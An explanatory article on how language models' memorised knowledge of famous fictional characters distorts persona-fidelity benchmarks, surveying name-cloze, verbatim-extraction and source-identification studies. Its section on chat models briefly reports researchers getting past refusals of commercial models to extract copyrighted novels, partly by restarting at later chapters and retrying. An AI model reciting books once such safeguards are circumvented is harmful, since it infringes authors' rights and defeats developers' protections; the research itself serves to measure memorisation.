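# What language models already know about famous fictional characters, and how it distorts persona-fidelity tests

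## What does a persona-fidelity test measure, and why are so many built on famous characters?

A persona-fidelity test measures how closely a language model playing a particular person matches that person's knowledge, speech, personality or behaviour. The person may be a character in a novel, a historical figure or an ordinary member of the public. The quality of the imitation has some practical importance because companies sell chatbots that speak as fictional characters, and researchers have language models answer surveys and write social media posts in place of real people.

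Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, which includes novels, scripts and encyclopedia articles. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Further training to follow instructions and answer as an assistant turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in a chat window. A role-playing agent is a language model that speaks and acts as a particular person, either through training or through instructions in the prompt. The description of the person in the prompt is called the profile.

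Researchers mostly build role-playing agents on instruction-tuned models, because "act as this person" is an instruction. But the model learns much of what it knows about the person before instruction tuning. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the examples of Hermione Granger and Socrates, whom a model learns about from books and encyclopedias in the first stage of training, before anyone has written a profile.

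The survey separates persona fidelity from general role-playing skill, such as holding a fluent conversation without breaking off to say "As an AI model". Within fidelity, it treats style and knowledge as the surface, and personality and thinking as the deeper layer. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, to refer to behaviour, so a model can recall every fact about a person correctly and still act out of character. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Hermione Granger skipping a class.

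### One test item from start to finish

*INCHARACTER* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its test with Zhong Li, a character in the video game *Genshin Impact*. His profile describes a mysterious, elegant man from a place called Liyue who seems detached from earthly concerns. The example question comes from the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire that scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers had a language model rephrase each item as an open question, then checked the results by hand. The item "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences", which counts towards openness, became "Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?" The agent playing Zhong Li replies that art is everywhere in Liyue and transcends reality.

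A judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares the answers of the model under test, then rates the agent in one of two ways. It may convert the single answer into a questionnaire option (a 5, for "strongly agree"), after which the questionnaire's own scoring rules give the trait score. Or it may read all the answers that bear on openness and rate the trait directly, which in this case gives 3.9 out of 5. The reference is the label "open", given to Zhong Li by people familiar with him. Since 3.9 is above the midpoint of the scale, the agent matches the reference, and Zhong Li's openness counts as correct.

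The score is the share of such agreements across all characters and traits. The best figure Wang and colleagues report is 80.7%, on a second questionnaire, 16Personalities, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the researchers asked the agents to pick a number for each item instead of interviewing them, agreement on the same questionnaire was only 65.6%.

The judge makes mistakes too. On 100 cases that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4 was 89% accurate at rating whole traits. On another 100, it was 71% accurate at converting single answers into scores, with half credit for a miss of one point. Newer judges are better at catching gross errors but still weak on subtle ones. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to score responses that did or did not fit a personality profile. When the wrong profile was the direct opposite of the right one, GPT-5.4 almost always scored the fitting response higher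 (an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance). When the mismatch involved a different trait, the AUC fell to 0.78.

Wang and colleagues also worried that the judge might simply reproduce a famous character's personality type from memory, so they hid the character's name from it. The agent under test still had the name in its prompt.

### Where the reference answer comes from

The most direct reference is the original dialogue. In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take a conversation from a novel and give the model the setting, the characters' profiles and their motives. The model then plays each character in turn to produce its own version of the scene. A judge model compares this with the scene in the book and deducts points for faults, using a written rubric. But a character could have said many other things and still been in character. Chen and colleagues also note that advanced language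 models typically write the reference responses, so many answers treated as original do not come from the source work.

For questions about a character's personality, researchers can use crowd votes. The Personality Database is a website where people vote on the personality types of fictional characters and some real people, and the InCharacter test turns those votes into labels. If more than 60% of voters call a character extroverted, the label is "extrovert"; if fewer than 40% do, it is "introvert"; and if the share is in between, the trait does not count towards the accuracy score. Zhong Li, for example, is labelled ISTJ, a four-letter type whose first letter stands for introversion. The votes record a character's reputation among fans, which is probably the best standard available for a fictional character.

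A more laborious alternative is to have someone who knows the character fill in a psychological questionnaire on the character's behalf. For openness, an annotator chooses a number from 1 ("very uncurious") to 5 ("very curious"), or an X if the trait does not apply. Wang and colleagues collected 93 sets of ratings for their 32 characters, each covering 73 dimensions from 14 questionnaires. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 depending on the questionnaire, so even people who know the characters disagree about their personalities. The questionnaire scores are also not fully independent of the crowd votes, because the researchers excluded annotators who disagreed with the Personality Database on more than two labels for a character.

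The last common reference is the choice the character makes in the plot. LifeChoice, a multiple-choice test that uses this reference, covers 1,462 characters from 388 books, according to the CoSER paper. An item about Hermione might be set when Ron walks out on the search for Voldemort's Horcruxes, and she can either go after him for good or stay with Harry. In the book, she stays. Multiple choice makes marking easy and avoids the problem that a character could reasonably say many different things. But anyone who has read the seventh book can answer without thinking about what Hermione is like.

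Some tests have no reference answer, so the judge model uses the profile to assess whether the response fits. Chen and colleagues think this works for style and general conversational ability, but less well for a character's knowledge and thoughts, because the judge may lack the information to assess them, particularly if the character is obscure.

### Four benchmarks

CharacterEval (Tu et al., 2024) is a Chinese test with 77 characters from books and scripts. The model receives a profile and the dialogue so far, then continues the conversation. A judge trained for the task scores the result from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency, accurate knowledge of the character and utterances that suit the persona (Peng and Chen, 2026, *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*).

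*RoleAgent* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoleAgentBench, which contains 128 roles from 20 English and 5 Chinese scripts. In its four tasks, the agent answers true-or-false questions about its own identity, reacts to different people, writes open replies to another character, and summarizes what it remembers. GPT-4 helped write the questions and reference answers from the scripts, and human annotators revised them. The score for open replies is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (GPT-4 or a person) prefers one agent's answer to another's.

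InCharacter is the personality interview given to Zhong Li. Its 32 characters include Sheldon Cooper, James Bond and Shrek, and a quarter of them come from *Harry Potter*.

CoSER is by far the largest, with 17,966 characters and 29,798 conversations from 771 books. A language model extracted the conversations and wrote the profiles. Wang and colleagues trained role-playing models on this material and held back the final tenth of each book's plot for testing. This keeps the test scenes out of their own training data, but the scenes may already have been in the underlying model's pretraining data.

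These tests remain in use. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CoSER and CharacterEval as widely used and reports results on both.

### Why fame is convenient

A fidelity test does not need a fictional character. Shin and colleagues gave twelve models, three of them base models, personas such as "introverted person", and checked whether their interviews, essays and social media posts fitted. Such a persona does not come from a book, so a model cannot draw on training data about a particular person. But the persona is only one adjective, with no past, friends, manner of speaking or decisions to compare with the model's. A researcher who wants to test the portrayal of a whole person needs a great deal of material about one, and fiction readily supplies it.

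One reason to build tests on famous characters is that much of the material already exists. CoSER started from the top 1,000 titles on a Goodreads list of the "Best Books Ever" and obtained the text of 771. Wikipedia and fan encyclopedias have summaries of well-known characters that can serve as profiles. Fans have also rated many characters' personalities. Wang and colleagues included a character in InCharacter only if it had at least ten annotations on the Personality Database for each of two questionnaires and an existing chatbot on the commercial site Character.ai.

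Chen and colleagues point out that it is also hard to recruit annotators who know a complicated character well enough to judge a portrayal. This is presumably easier for Harry Potter than for the hero of a forgotten novel, and for a private individual the only qualified judges are friends and family. Peng and Chen cite the difficulty of collecting good data at scale as a main reason tests on lesser-known real people remain scarce.

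But each of these conveniences favors famous characters. People have written a lot about those characters, and developers train language models on that writing.

InCharacter's prompt for Hermione Granger tells the model to act like her, to reuse original lines from *Harry Potter* when a question relates to the novel, and to "know all of the knowledge of Hermione." Its three-sentence description presents a smart, diligent and confident young witch who loves learning, knows a lot about magic, reasons from facts and is good at solving problems. The software can also supply samples of her dialogue. The description doesn't establish how anxious or kind she is, but the Big Five Inventory covers both traits. A model that has learned the novels can answer anyway, and the prompt in effect orders it to. A prompt containing only "You are Hermione Granger" would quite possibly produce much the same answers.

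### Two questions behind one score

Whether this is a defect depends on what the test is for. Someone who runs a Hermione chatbot wants to know whether the model portrays Hermione well. For that purpose, prior knowledge, meaning whatever the model learned about her in training, is legitimate, because users expect her to know who Ron is. Chen and colleagues list accurate recall of a character's identity, relationships and experiences among the things a good agent must manage. Even for this purpose, though, a model that recites a line from the book hasn't yet shown that it can play her in a scene Rowling never wrote.

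A tester may instead want to know whether the model can portray anyone from a description, as would a researcher who simulates survey respondents or a game studio with a newly written cast. The model then has to infer from the profile and the situation what the person would say or do. It can fairly use general knowledge of people, for instance that diligent students tend to worry about exams, but not knowledge of the particular character, because it will have no such knowledge of the next person it portrays. The part of the score that comes from knowing the character is contamination, and experiments disagree widely about how large it is. Peng and Chen conclude that skill at playing famous figures need not carry over to lesser-known people.

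Suppose two models each match Hermione's labels on four of five traits. One relies on what it learned about the novels in training and ignores the profile in the prompt. The other was never trained on text about her and infers everything from the prompt. Both get the same score. If the character is instead a retired bus driver in Leeds whom nobody has written about, described in three sentences, the second model can use the same method. The first would have to infer his traits too, and it may do that well, but its Hermione score is no evidence that it can.

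## How much of popular fiction can language models recite or recognise?

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose which books they trained on, so researchers test the finished models for knowledge of particular books, mostly in three ways. In a name cloze, the model fills in a character's name that has been removed from a passage. In an extraction test, it must continue a passage word for word from its opening. In source identification, it must name the book, film or series that an excerpt comes from.

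Tests of recitation are much harder than tests of recognition. Someone who has watched a few episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* could probably name the show from half a page of script, but could not recite the page.

### Filling in a missing name

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, built their name cloze from passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain one character's name and no other names of any kind. They blanked out the name, told the model that it had seen the passage in training, and required a guess. In one passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family carry baskets of seed-yams to the farm after heavy rain, and the planting begins. GPT-4 correctly guessed the man's name, Okonkwo.

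The passages contain very few clues to the correct name. One of the researchers took the test using only the text on the page and scored 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would score 0.6%.

*Speak, Memory* (Chang et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4, both instruction-tuned, on 100 passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction. The works were novels from before 1923, Pulitzer nominees, bestsellers, novels by Black authors, fiction from outside the US and Britain, and genre fiction. GPT-4 correctly supplied the missing name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first *Harry Potter* novel, 57% from *1984* and 51% from *The Fellowship of the Ring*. ChatGPT scored 82%, 43%, 30% and 20% on the same books.

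Most books scored far lower. GPT-4 averaged 24.4% on the pre-1923 novels and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but no other category rose above 5.4%. It averaged 3.3% on bestsellers and 1.7% on novels by Black authors. Of the 20 in-copyright books on which GPT-4 scored highest, 12 were science fiction or fantasy, including *The Hunger Games*, *Dune* and *A Game of Thrones*. This skew complicates persona-fidelity tests such as InCharacter, which draws heavily on *Harry Potter*.

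Chang and colleagues also counted how often short strings from each book appear on the web. Google returned an average of 3,074 results per ten-word string from the first *Harry Potter* novel, 92 for *The Hunger Games* and 41 for *A Game of Thrones*. Books with more results tended to have higher name-cloze scores, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the web results and the scores, since people widely copy, quote and discuss popular books.

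When both models guessed wrong on books outside the comparison, they also gave names from novels they knew well more often than names from novels they barely knew. A model can therefore give a well-known character's name when asked about an unrelated story.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a correct name does not prove that the model has memorised the passage. They list the name cloze among tests that use very short answers and have no comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen. The criticism is fair if the question is whether GPT-4 stored Achebe's sentence, since it might have worked out "Okonkwo" from the yams and machetes because it knew what the novel is about. But this hardly matters for a persona test, because the model knows the novel either way. Blind guessing does not plausibly explain the high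 scores, since GPT-4 scored only 1.7% on the group it knew least.

In one case, the researchers could also check the method against the training data. BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words rather than follow instructions, scored close to zero on nearly every book, but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers found the novel in BookCorpus, one of BERT's training sets.

The 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT are long out of date, but later work with a stricter test has found several of the same works to be especially familiar to language models.

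### Continuing a passage word for word

Correctly continuing the first sentence of *Harry Potter* is weak evidence that a model has stored the novel, because the match is short and the sentence is famous. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive," for example, a model might add that they "were proud to say that they were perfectly normal". Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum match as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A shorter match may be a stock phrase or a lucky guess.

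Cooper also distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised a passage if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) hold the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. Extracting a long passage shows that the model has memorised it, but a model can also memorise passages that nobody manages to extract.

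Earlier extraction tests let the model write one continuation and marked it right or wrong. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculate how probable the right continuation is. They take 100 tokens from a book and use the first 50 as the prompt. They then read off the probability that the model gives to each of the next 50 tokens in turn, and multiply:

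p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first correct token, and so on. Their product, p, is the extraction probability, the chance that the model produces the exact passage when given the prompt. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries, which requires an average of roughly 87% per token.

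A passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows why measuring a passage's probability is better than marking a single attempt. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave the start of the passage to Llama 1 13B, a base model from Meta. When the model took the likeliest token at every step, it produced a slightly altered version of Fitzgerald's text, so the older test would record a failure. But the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, or about one try in seven. Including two near-identical versions raised the total to 35.8%.

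To measure a whole book, the 2025 study slides its 100-token window through the text ten letters at a time. The book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside at least one extractable continuation. The researchers tested 14 models with public weights, all as text-completion models, not chatbots. The 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The researchers picked half at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

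The method seems sound. Novels published in 2025, after the training of Llama 3.1, produced no hits apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, even with Llama 3.1 70B, the base model that had memorised the most. But its coverage of the first *Harry Potter* novel was 96.3%, and it had memorised effectively all of *1984*. Its coverage was 49.1% for *The Alchemist*, about 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and under 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey.

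The contrast between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* depends heavily on the model. The table uses a stricter threshold, an extraction probability of at least 1%. All three models are base models trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Base model | Coverage of *Harry Potter* | Coverage of *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

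A model therefore can't always recite a book that was in its training data. Larger models generally recite more, but size isn't the only factor. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B are about as large as Llama 3.1 70B, yet their coverage of *The Alchemist* was only 3.9% and 5.8%, respectively.

An average across many books hides how much a model can recite from a famous one. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it also produced a nearly exact copy of a 304-page *Harry Potter* novel. Cooper and colleagues prompted it with just "Mr. and Mrs. D", then repeatedly fed its own output back as the prompt. The only other text they supplied was a chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped.

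Even so, extraction figures probably understate what a model has stored. Longer prompts alone raised the coverage of *Beloved* to nearly 80%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison between an old novel and a new one by the same author that came out after Llama 3.1's training. One pair was *The Hunger Games* and *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series. The model can't have memorised the new novel, so the probability of its most probable passage shows how high general skill at predicting the author's prose can reach. (The researchers first removed quotations from older works, such as Poe's "The Raven".) Any passage in the old novel with a higher probability counts as memorised.

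By this measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The thriller *Killer Instinct* had only one qualifying passage. But much of this memorised text is impractical to extract. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could reliably extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

### What chat models will recite

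Role-playing agents mostly run on instruction-tuned models, so results from base models don't carry over automatically. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) distinguishes the Llama model that reproduced *Harry Potter* from the chatbot that Meta derived from it. Cooper notes that chat models seldom reproduce training text under the standard test. The test relies on the model continuing whatever text it gets, but a chat model has learned to reply to a user, and developers add safeguards against reciting books.

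*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial chat models in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening of a novel, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, and neither refused the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers bypassed their safeguards, the results ranged from nearly complete novels to nothing.

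*Harry Potter* was again exceptional. The researchers tried thirteen books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, and most runs still recovered 10% or less. All four models failed at the first step on the control, a novel published in July 2025. The percentages show that instruction tuning had not erased the memorised text, but they shouldn't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model.

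Further training can also make models reproduce memorised text that they don't normally output. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) got several chat models to produce long passages of novels by training them to expand plot summaries. Cooper disputes the paper's estimates of how much of each book the models had memorised.

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams centred on A. Feder Cooper, and the commercial models tested were a year old by late 2026. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the *Harry Potter* result, which has appeared in several unrelated models. But because of the models' age, the 76.8% figure may not apply to Google's current models.

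### Naming the source

Identifying the source of a passage requires much less than reciting it. For *Memorization Over Reasoning?*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) assembled the Fictional Works Dataset, which has five excerpts from each of 40 works: 20 novels, 11 television series and 9 films. The 200 excerpts average 312 words. In one example, the speakers are two couples, Penny, Amy, Sheldon and Leonard, who have been comparing their relationships. One of them proposes taking on "Koothrappali and his dog" next. The correct answer is *The Big Bang Theory*.

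GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, named the right work for 96% of the excerpts without being given options. The researchers then changed the text to find out which clues the model was using. They ran each version twice, once asking for a direct answer and once letting the model reason first.

| Version of the excerpt | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 98% |
| Names replaced with labels such as "P0" | 82% | 86% |
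| Names replaced with other names | 74% | 80% |
| Other distinctive terms replaced | 96% | 96% |
| Names and distinctive terms replaced | 72% | 80% |

Changing the names caused nearly all of the drop in the models' performance. Changing other distinctive terms alone, such as unusual places or catchphrases, made almost no difference. False names also lowered performance more than blank labels did, perhaps because a false name suggests another story as well as removing a clue.

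The length of the excerpt matters once the names are changed. With the original names, GPT-4o scored 96% on only 25 words. With other names, it scored 26% on 25 words, 52% on 100 words and 74% on the full excerpt, presumably because longer excerpts contain more situations and relationships it can recognise.

Jiang and Ferraro also compared several kinds of replacement name. A line addressed to Phoebe, from *Friends*, might go to Susan, Xiaomei or "Speaker A" instead. For this comparison they used a harder task, in which GPT-4o had to work out which character was speaking:

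| Replacement | Speakers identified |
|---|---|
| None | 52.1% |
| Names from another language | 35.5% |
| Names from the same language | 34.2% |
| Names from another language, gender switched | 20.2% |
| Neutral labels | 16.7% |
| Names from the same language, gender switched | 15.5% |
| Original names, gender switched | 7.3% |

Some of these drops in score may have little to do with recognition. If Phoebe's friends address her by a man's name, a model that would have recognised her may pick a male character instead. The lowest score came from shuffling the show's own names between men and women, which points the model to the wrong person. Neutral labels also did worse here than ordinary new names, the reverse of what happened in source identification, so the best way to disguise a character depends on the task. For other tasks, Jiang and Ferraro chose names from another culture with the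 gender switched.

They describe the 96% as a sign of verbatim memory, which seems too strong. A person who had read one review of *The Big Bang Theory* could connect Sheldon, Leonard and Penny with the show without remembering any of its dialogue. The result does show that GPT-4o could identify the source almost every time, and usually even when the names were wrong, which is enough to distort a persona test.

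### Why a model that cannot recite a novel may still know its characters

A character may be unsafe to use even if an extraction test fails to recover the book's text. Pythia 12B, for example, was trained on the full text of *Harry Potter* but can recite almost none of it. An extraction test can't distinguish a model that never saw the book from one that trained on it and retained the story but not the exact wording.

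When Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 continue the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, no passage it wrote was close enough to the original to count. The model still used Martin's characters and more or less his plot, in a scene where Ser Waymar Royce faces the Others in a snowy wood, says "For the Watch", and dies in an unequal sword fight while Will looks on helplessly. The researchers noticed the same thing in the output of all four chat models, but they didn't measure how common it was.

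Chat models may also refuse to recite text they have memorised. GPT-4.1 tended to stop at the end of a first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text by restarting it at the beginning of later chapters and retrying after refusals.

A model can know a novel's characters without having trained on the novel. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Given passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could continue only a few widely copied quotations that it had almost certainly learned elsewhere, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Models from several companies could also reproduce famous lines from *Beloved*, though some of these models may never have trained on the complete novel.

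The same should be even more true of characters than of quotations, because people often write about characters without quoting the book. Plot summaries, reviews, fan encyclopedias, forum arguments and fan fiction all describe Hermione. Some of these are probably more useful than the novels for answering a personality questionnaire, because fans state outright that she is diligent, while Rowling mostly shows it through her behaviour over thousands of pages. A model trained on a hundred such fan pages can rate Hermione's conscientiousness even if it can't continue a single sentence from the novels.

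The reverse inference is safer, though not certain. A model that can recite most of *Harry Potter* has stored a great deal about Hermione, but an extraction test doesn't show that it can judge from those scenes how anxious or kind she is. Someone choosing characters for a fidelity test would do better to ask the model about each candidate directly, which takes a few prompts and covers the traits and relationships the test will score.

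## What can a model say about a character when given only the name?

The simplest way to find out what a model already knows about a character is to leave the character's profile out of the prompt. In a name-only test, the prompt might be just "You are Hermione Granger from *Harry Potter*", followed by a personality questionnaire, a question about her opinions or an invitation to chat. The tester then compares the answers with the views of people who know the character.

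A good match doesn't always indicate knowledge. A model that described everyone as kind, hard-working and calm would be right about a great many heroes. The tester therefore also needs the model's answers to the same questions with no name, or with a name that nobody has written about. (Experiments that vary the name and the profile separately use the name-only score as one of their conditions.)

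### Facts and speech

Facts are the easiest part to mark. Shen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RoleEval*, wrote 6,000 multiple-choice questions about 300 famous people and fictional characters, 20 for each. The questions cover attributes, relationships and experiences, and come with no background text. One asks which of four events happened before Donald Trump invested in a football team, the New Jersey Generals. (The answer is the completion of a Hyatt hotel.)

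This test works on base models even though they don't follow instructions. Shen and colleagues put five solved questions in the prompt, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token, and counted the most likely letter as its answer. Meta's original LLaMA 65B, a base model, got 53.0% of the English questions about internationally known figures right, compared with 25% for guessing. The 7B version got 30.2%. LLaMA 65B got only 32.5% on the same questions in Chinese, so how well a model answers questions about a character may depend heavily on the language.

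The scores don't fairly represent what the models know, because Shen and colleagues kept the questions about a character only if GPT-4 got between 30% and 90% of them right and beat GPT-3.5 by at least 15 points. This selection removes characters whom GPT-4 knows almost perfectly. It also accounts for part of the lead over other models that GPT-4 has with its score of 76.0% on the same English questions.

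RoleEval also gives some evidence of when models acquire this knowledge. Two Chinese base models, Baichuan-7B and Skywork-13B, scored near chance at their first saved checkpoints, after 220 billion and 500 billion tokens of training. Their scores rose steadily after about 500 billion tokens, before any instruction tuning. Pythia, which was trained on only 300 billion tokens, showed no such improvement. But a weak base model may know a fact and still fail to connect it with the letter of the correct answer, so a score near chance is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

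In-character speech is harder to grade. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ditto, which trains a chat model to play characters using dialogues the model wrote itself. The facts in those dialogues came from Wikidata and Wikipedia, although people sometimes describe Ditto as drawing the dialogues from the model's own knowledge. The model wrote questions and in-character answers with a character's article in its prompt. Lu and colleagues then removed the article, kept only a very brief introduction, and trained the model to give the same answers.

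The test gave the model little more than a name. A typical prompt told the model that it was Edward III, king of England, and the questions followed. None of the 100 test characters had appeared in the training dialogues. GPT-4-Turbo judged each answer against reference facts and scored it from 1 to 10.

| Model | Knowledge before Ditto | Knowledge after Ditto |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Chat 1.8B | 3.13 | 3.81 |
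| Qwen-Chat 7B | 3.87 | 4.97 |
| Qwen-Chat 14B | 4.15 | 6.03 |
| Qwen-Chat 72B | 4.92 | 6.64 |

Ditto can't have taught the models facts about characters who weren't in its dialogues, so the gains suggest that the models already had knowledge they weren't using. A name-only test of an ordinary chat model may therefore understate the model's knowledge.

Lu and colleagues also trained each model on dialogues written by the others. The smallest model's knowledge improved only slightly when it trained on the largest model's dialogues. The largest model, trained on the smallest's dialogues, did about as well as the 7B model trained on its own dialogues. They conclude that the underlying model limits how much a role-playing agent knows about its character, while almost any example dialogues will teach it to stay in the role. They measured how well agents stayed in the role by having the judge pick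 the speaker from four candidates, and the judge's accuracy for the 72B model rose from 54% to 90%. This test measures more than style, because an agent that mentions its war with France is easy to identify however it talks.

### Personality scores from a name

*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) gave the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5-Turbo while it played eight heroes and eight villains. The prompt named the character and told the model to think, behave and talk accordingly. Scores run from 1 to 5.

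| Character | Openness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 4.13 | 2.35 |
| Harry Potter | 4.35 | 4.43 | 2.25 |
| James Bond | 4.58 | 4.00 | 1.86 |
| Hannibal Lecter | 4.89 | 2.59 | 2.07 |
| Lord Voldemort | 4.10 | 1.28 | 3.68 |
| Ursula | 4.43 | 4.17 | 2.16 |

GPT-3.5 scored a plausible 4.43 for agreeableness when playing Harry Potter, but this is weak evidence that it knows the character, because it scored 4.13 when it wasn't playing anyone. Its score of 1.28 as Voldemort is much better evidence because it is far from that baseline. The model also distinguished between villains. Hannibal Lecter came out disagreeable but calm and extremely open to experience, which fits a cultured killer, whereas Voldemort came out disagreeable and unstable.

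Ursula, presumably the sea witch from *The Little Mermaid*, scored as slightly nicer than GPT-3.5's default. The model may not have associated the name with the sea witch, since "Ursula" without a film title could just as well mean the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin or Phoebe's twin sister in *Friends*.

The names alone may not explain the scores, because the published averages seem to combine results from name-only prompts with results from prompts that also described the character's experiences. Huang and colleagues found that the added description made no significant difference, but they don't give separate figures for each character. They also didn't compare the scores with human ratings of the same characters.

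In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 characters, giving it only the character's name and franchise. As Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, the model strongly agreed with the statement "I feel little concern for others". As Tony Soprano, it disagreed, explaining that family and friends mattered to him, though he wouldn't go out of his way for just anyone.

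Tony's answer shows why such a test is hard to mark. It imitates very well how a mob boss might see himself, but viewers who have watched him kill people might rate him quite differently. If the model is marked against viewers' ratings, it loses marks for being in character. Frising and Balcells checked only that the characters' scores fell within the range of some 300,000 human responses to the questionnaire, and a model could pass that check while getting individual characters wrong.

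A character's name still affects how current models answer, now that GPT-3.5 is obsolete. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Saim and Jiang (2026) gave GPT-5.4 everyday situations in which someone has to handle a feeling in front of another person, such as being bullied at work while a new colleague watches. The model chose between faking a different emotion, talking oneself into a different emotion ("deep acting") and showing the real one. With no persona, it chose deep acting 68.0% of the time. When they supplied only the names and source works of 50 characters, the share fell to 36.6%. It was almost the same, 36.9%, when they supplied forty human trait ratings per character without the name.

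The two kinds of prompt may have produced different portrayals. The percentages are averages over all 50 characters, and two sets of answers can have the same average but differ for most of the characters. The results for the other options also differed. GPT-5.4 faked an emotion 29.5% of the time when given the names and 20.5% when given the ratings.

### The "Which Character" ratings

A proper comparison needs human ratings of many characters. The Open Source Psychometrics Project has collected them through its online Statistical "Which Character" Personality Quiz. Volunteers pick the fictional worlds they know, then rate characters from those worlds on scales from 1 to 100 between two opposites, such as "cowardly" and "brave". The November 2023 release contains 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 scales, from 3.4 million anonymous raters.

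Each volunteer rates only about 20 combinations of character and scale, but the averages are fairly stable. In Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, the typical combination had 26 ratings. When the researchers split the raters randomly into halves, the two halves' average ratings on a given scale had a mean correlation of 0.87 across characters. The ratings capture a character's reputation, much like the votes on the Personality Database, but on hundreds of scales instead of a few type labels. (One scale runs from Coke to Pepsi.)

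The obvious use of these data is to ask a model where Hermione falls on each scale and correlate its answers with the averages. Geng and colleagues asked instead whether a model organises traits the way people do. People who rate a character as kind, for example, tend to rate that character as forgiving too. Geng and colleagues calculated this relation for every pair of traits:

Hᵢⱼ = corr(hᵢ, hⱼ)

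Here hᵢ is the list of average human ratings on trait i, one for each of 2,000 characters, and corr is the ordinary correlation.

For the model's side they used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. To study cunning, they took the five characters with the highest human ratings for it and the five with the lowest. A prompt might tell the model that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and ask what it would do in some situation. While it wrote its reply, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. Subtracting the average activations for one end of the scale from those for the other gave a list of numbers, vᵢ, for the trait. They then correlated every pair of these lists:

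Lᵢⱼ = corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The final score is the correlation between H and L over all pairs of traits. It would be 1 if the model related traits to one another exactly as the raters do, and about 0 if there were no connection. Geng and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on the same 220 traits:

| Prompt | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Trait words only | 0.635 |
| Character names only | 0.707 |
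| Names and trait words | 0.775 |

The highest figure, 0.775, comes from prompts that gave both the character's name and the trait. The name-only result is 0.707, which is still impressive because the model had to supply Baelish's cunning without any mention of it in the prompts.

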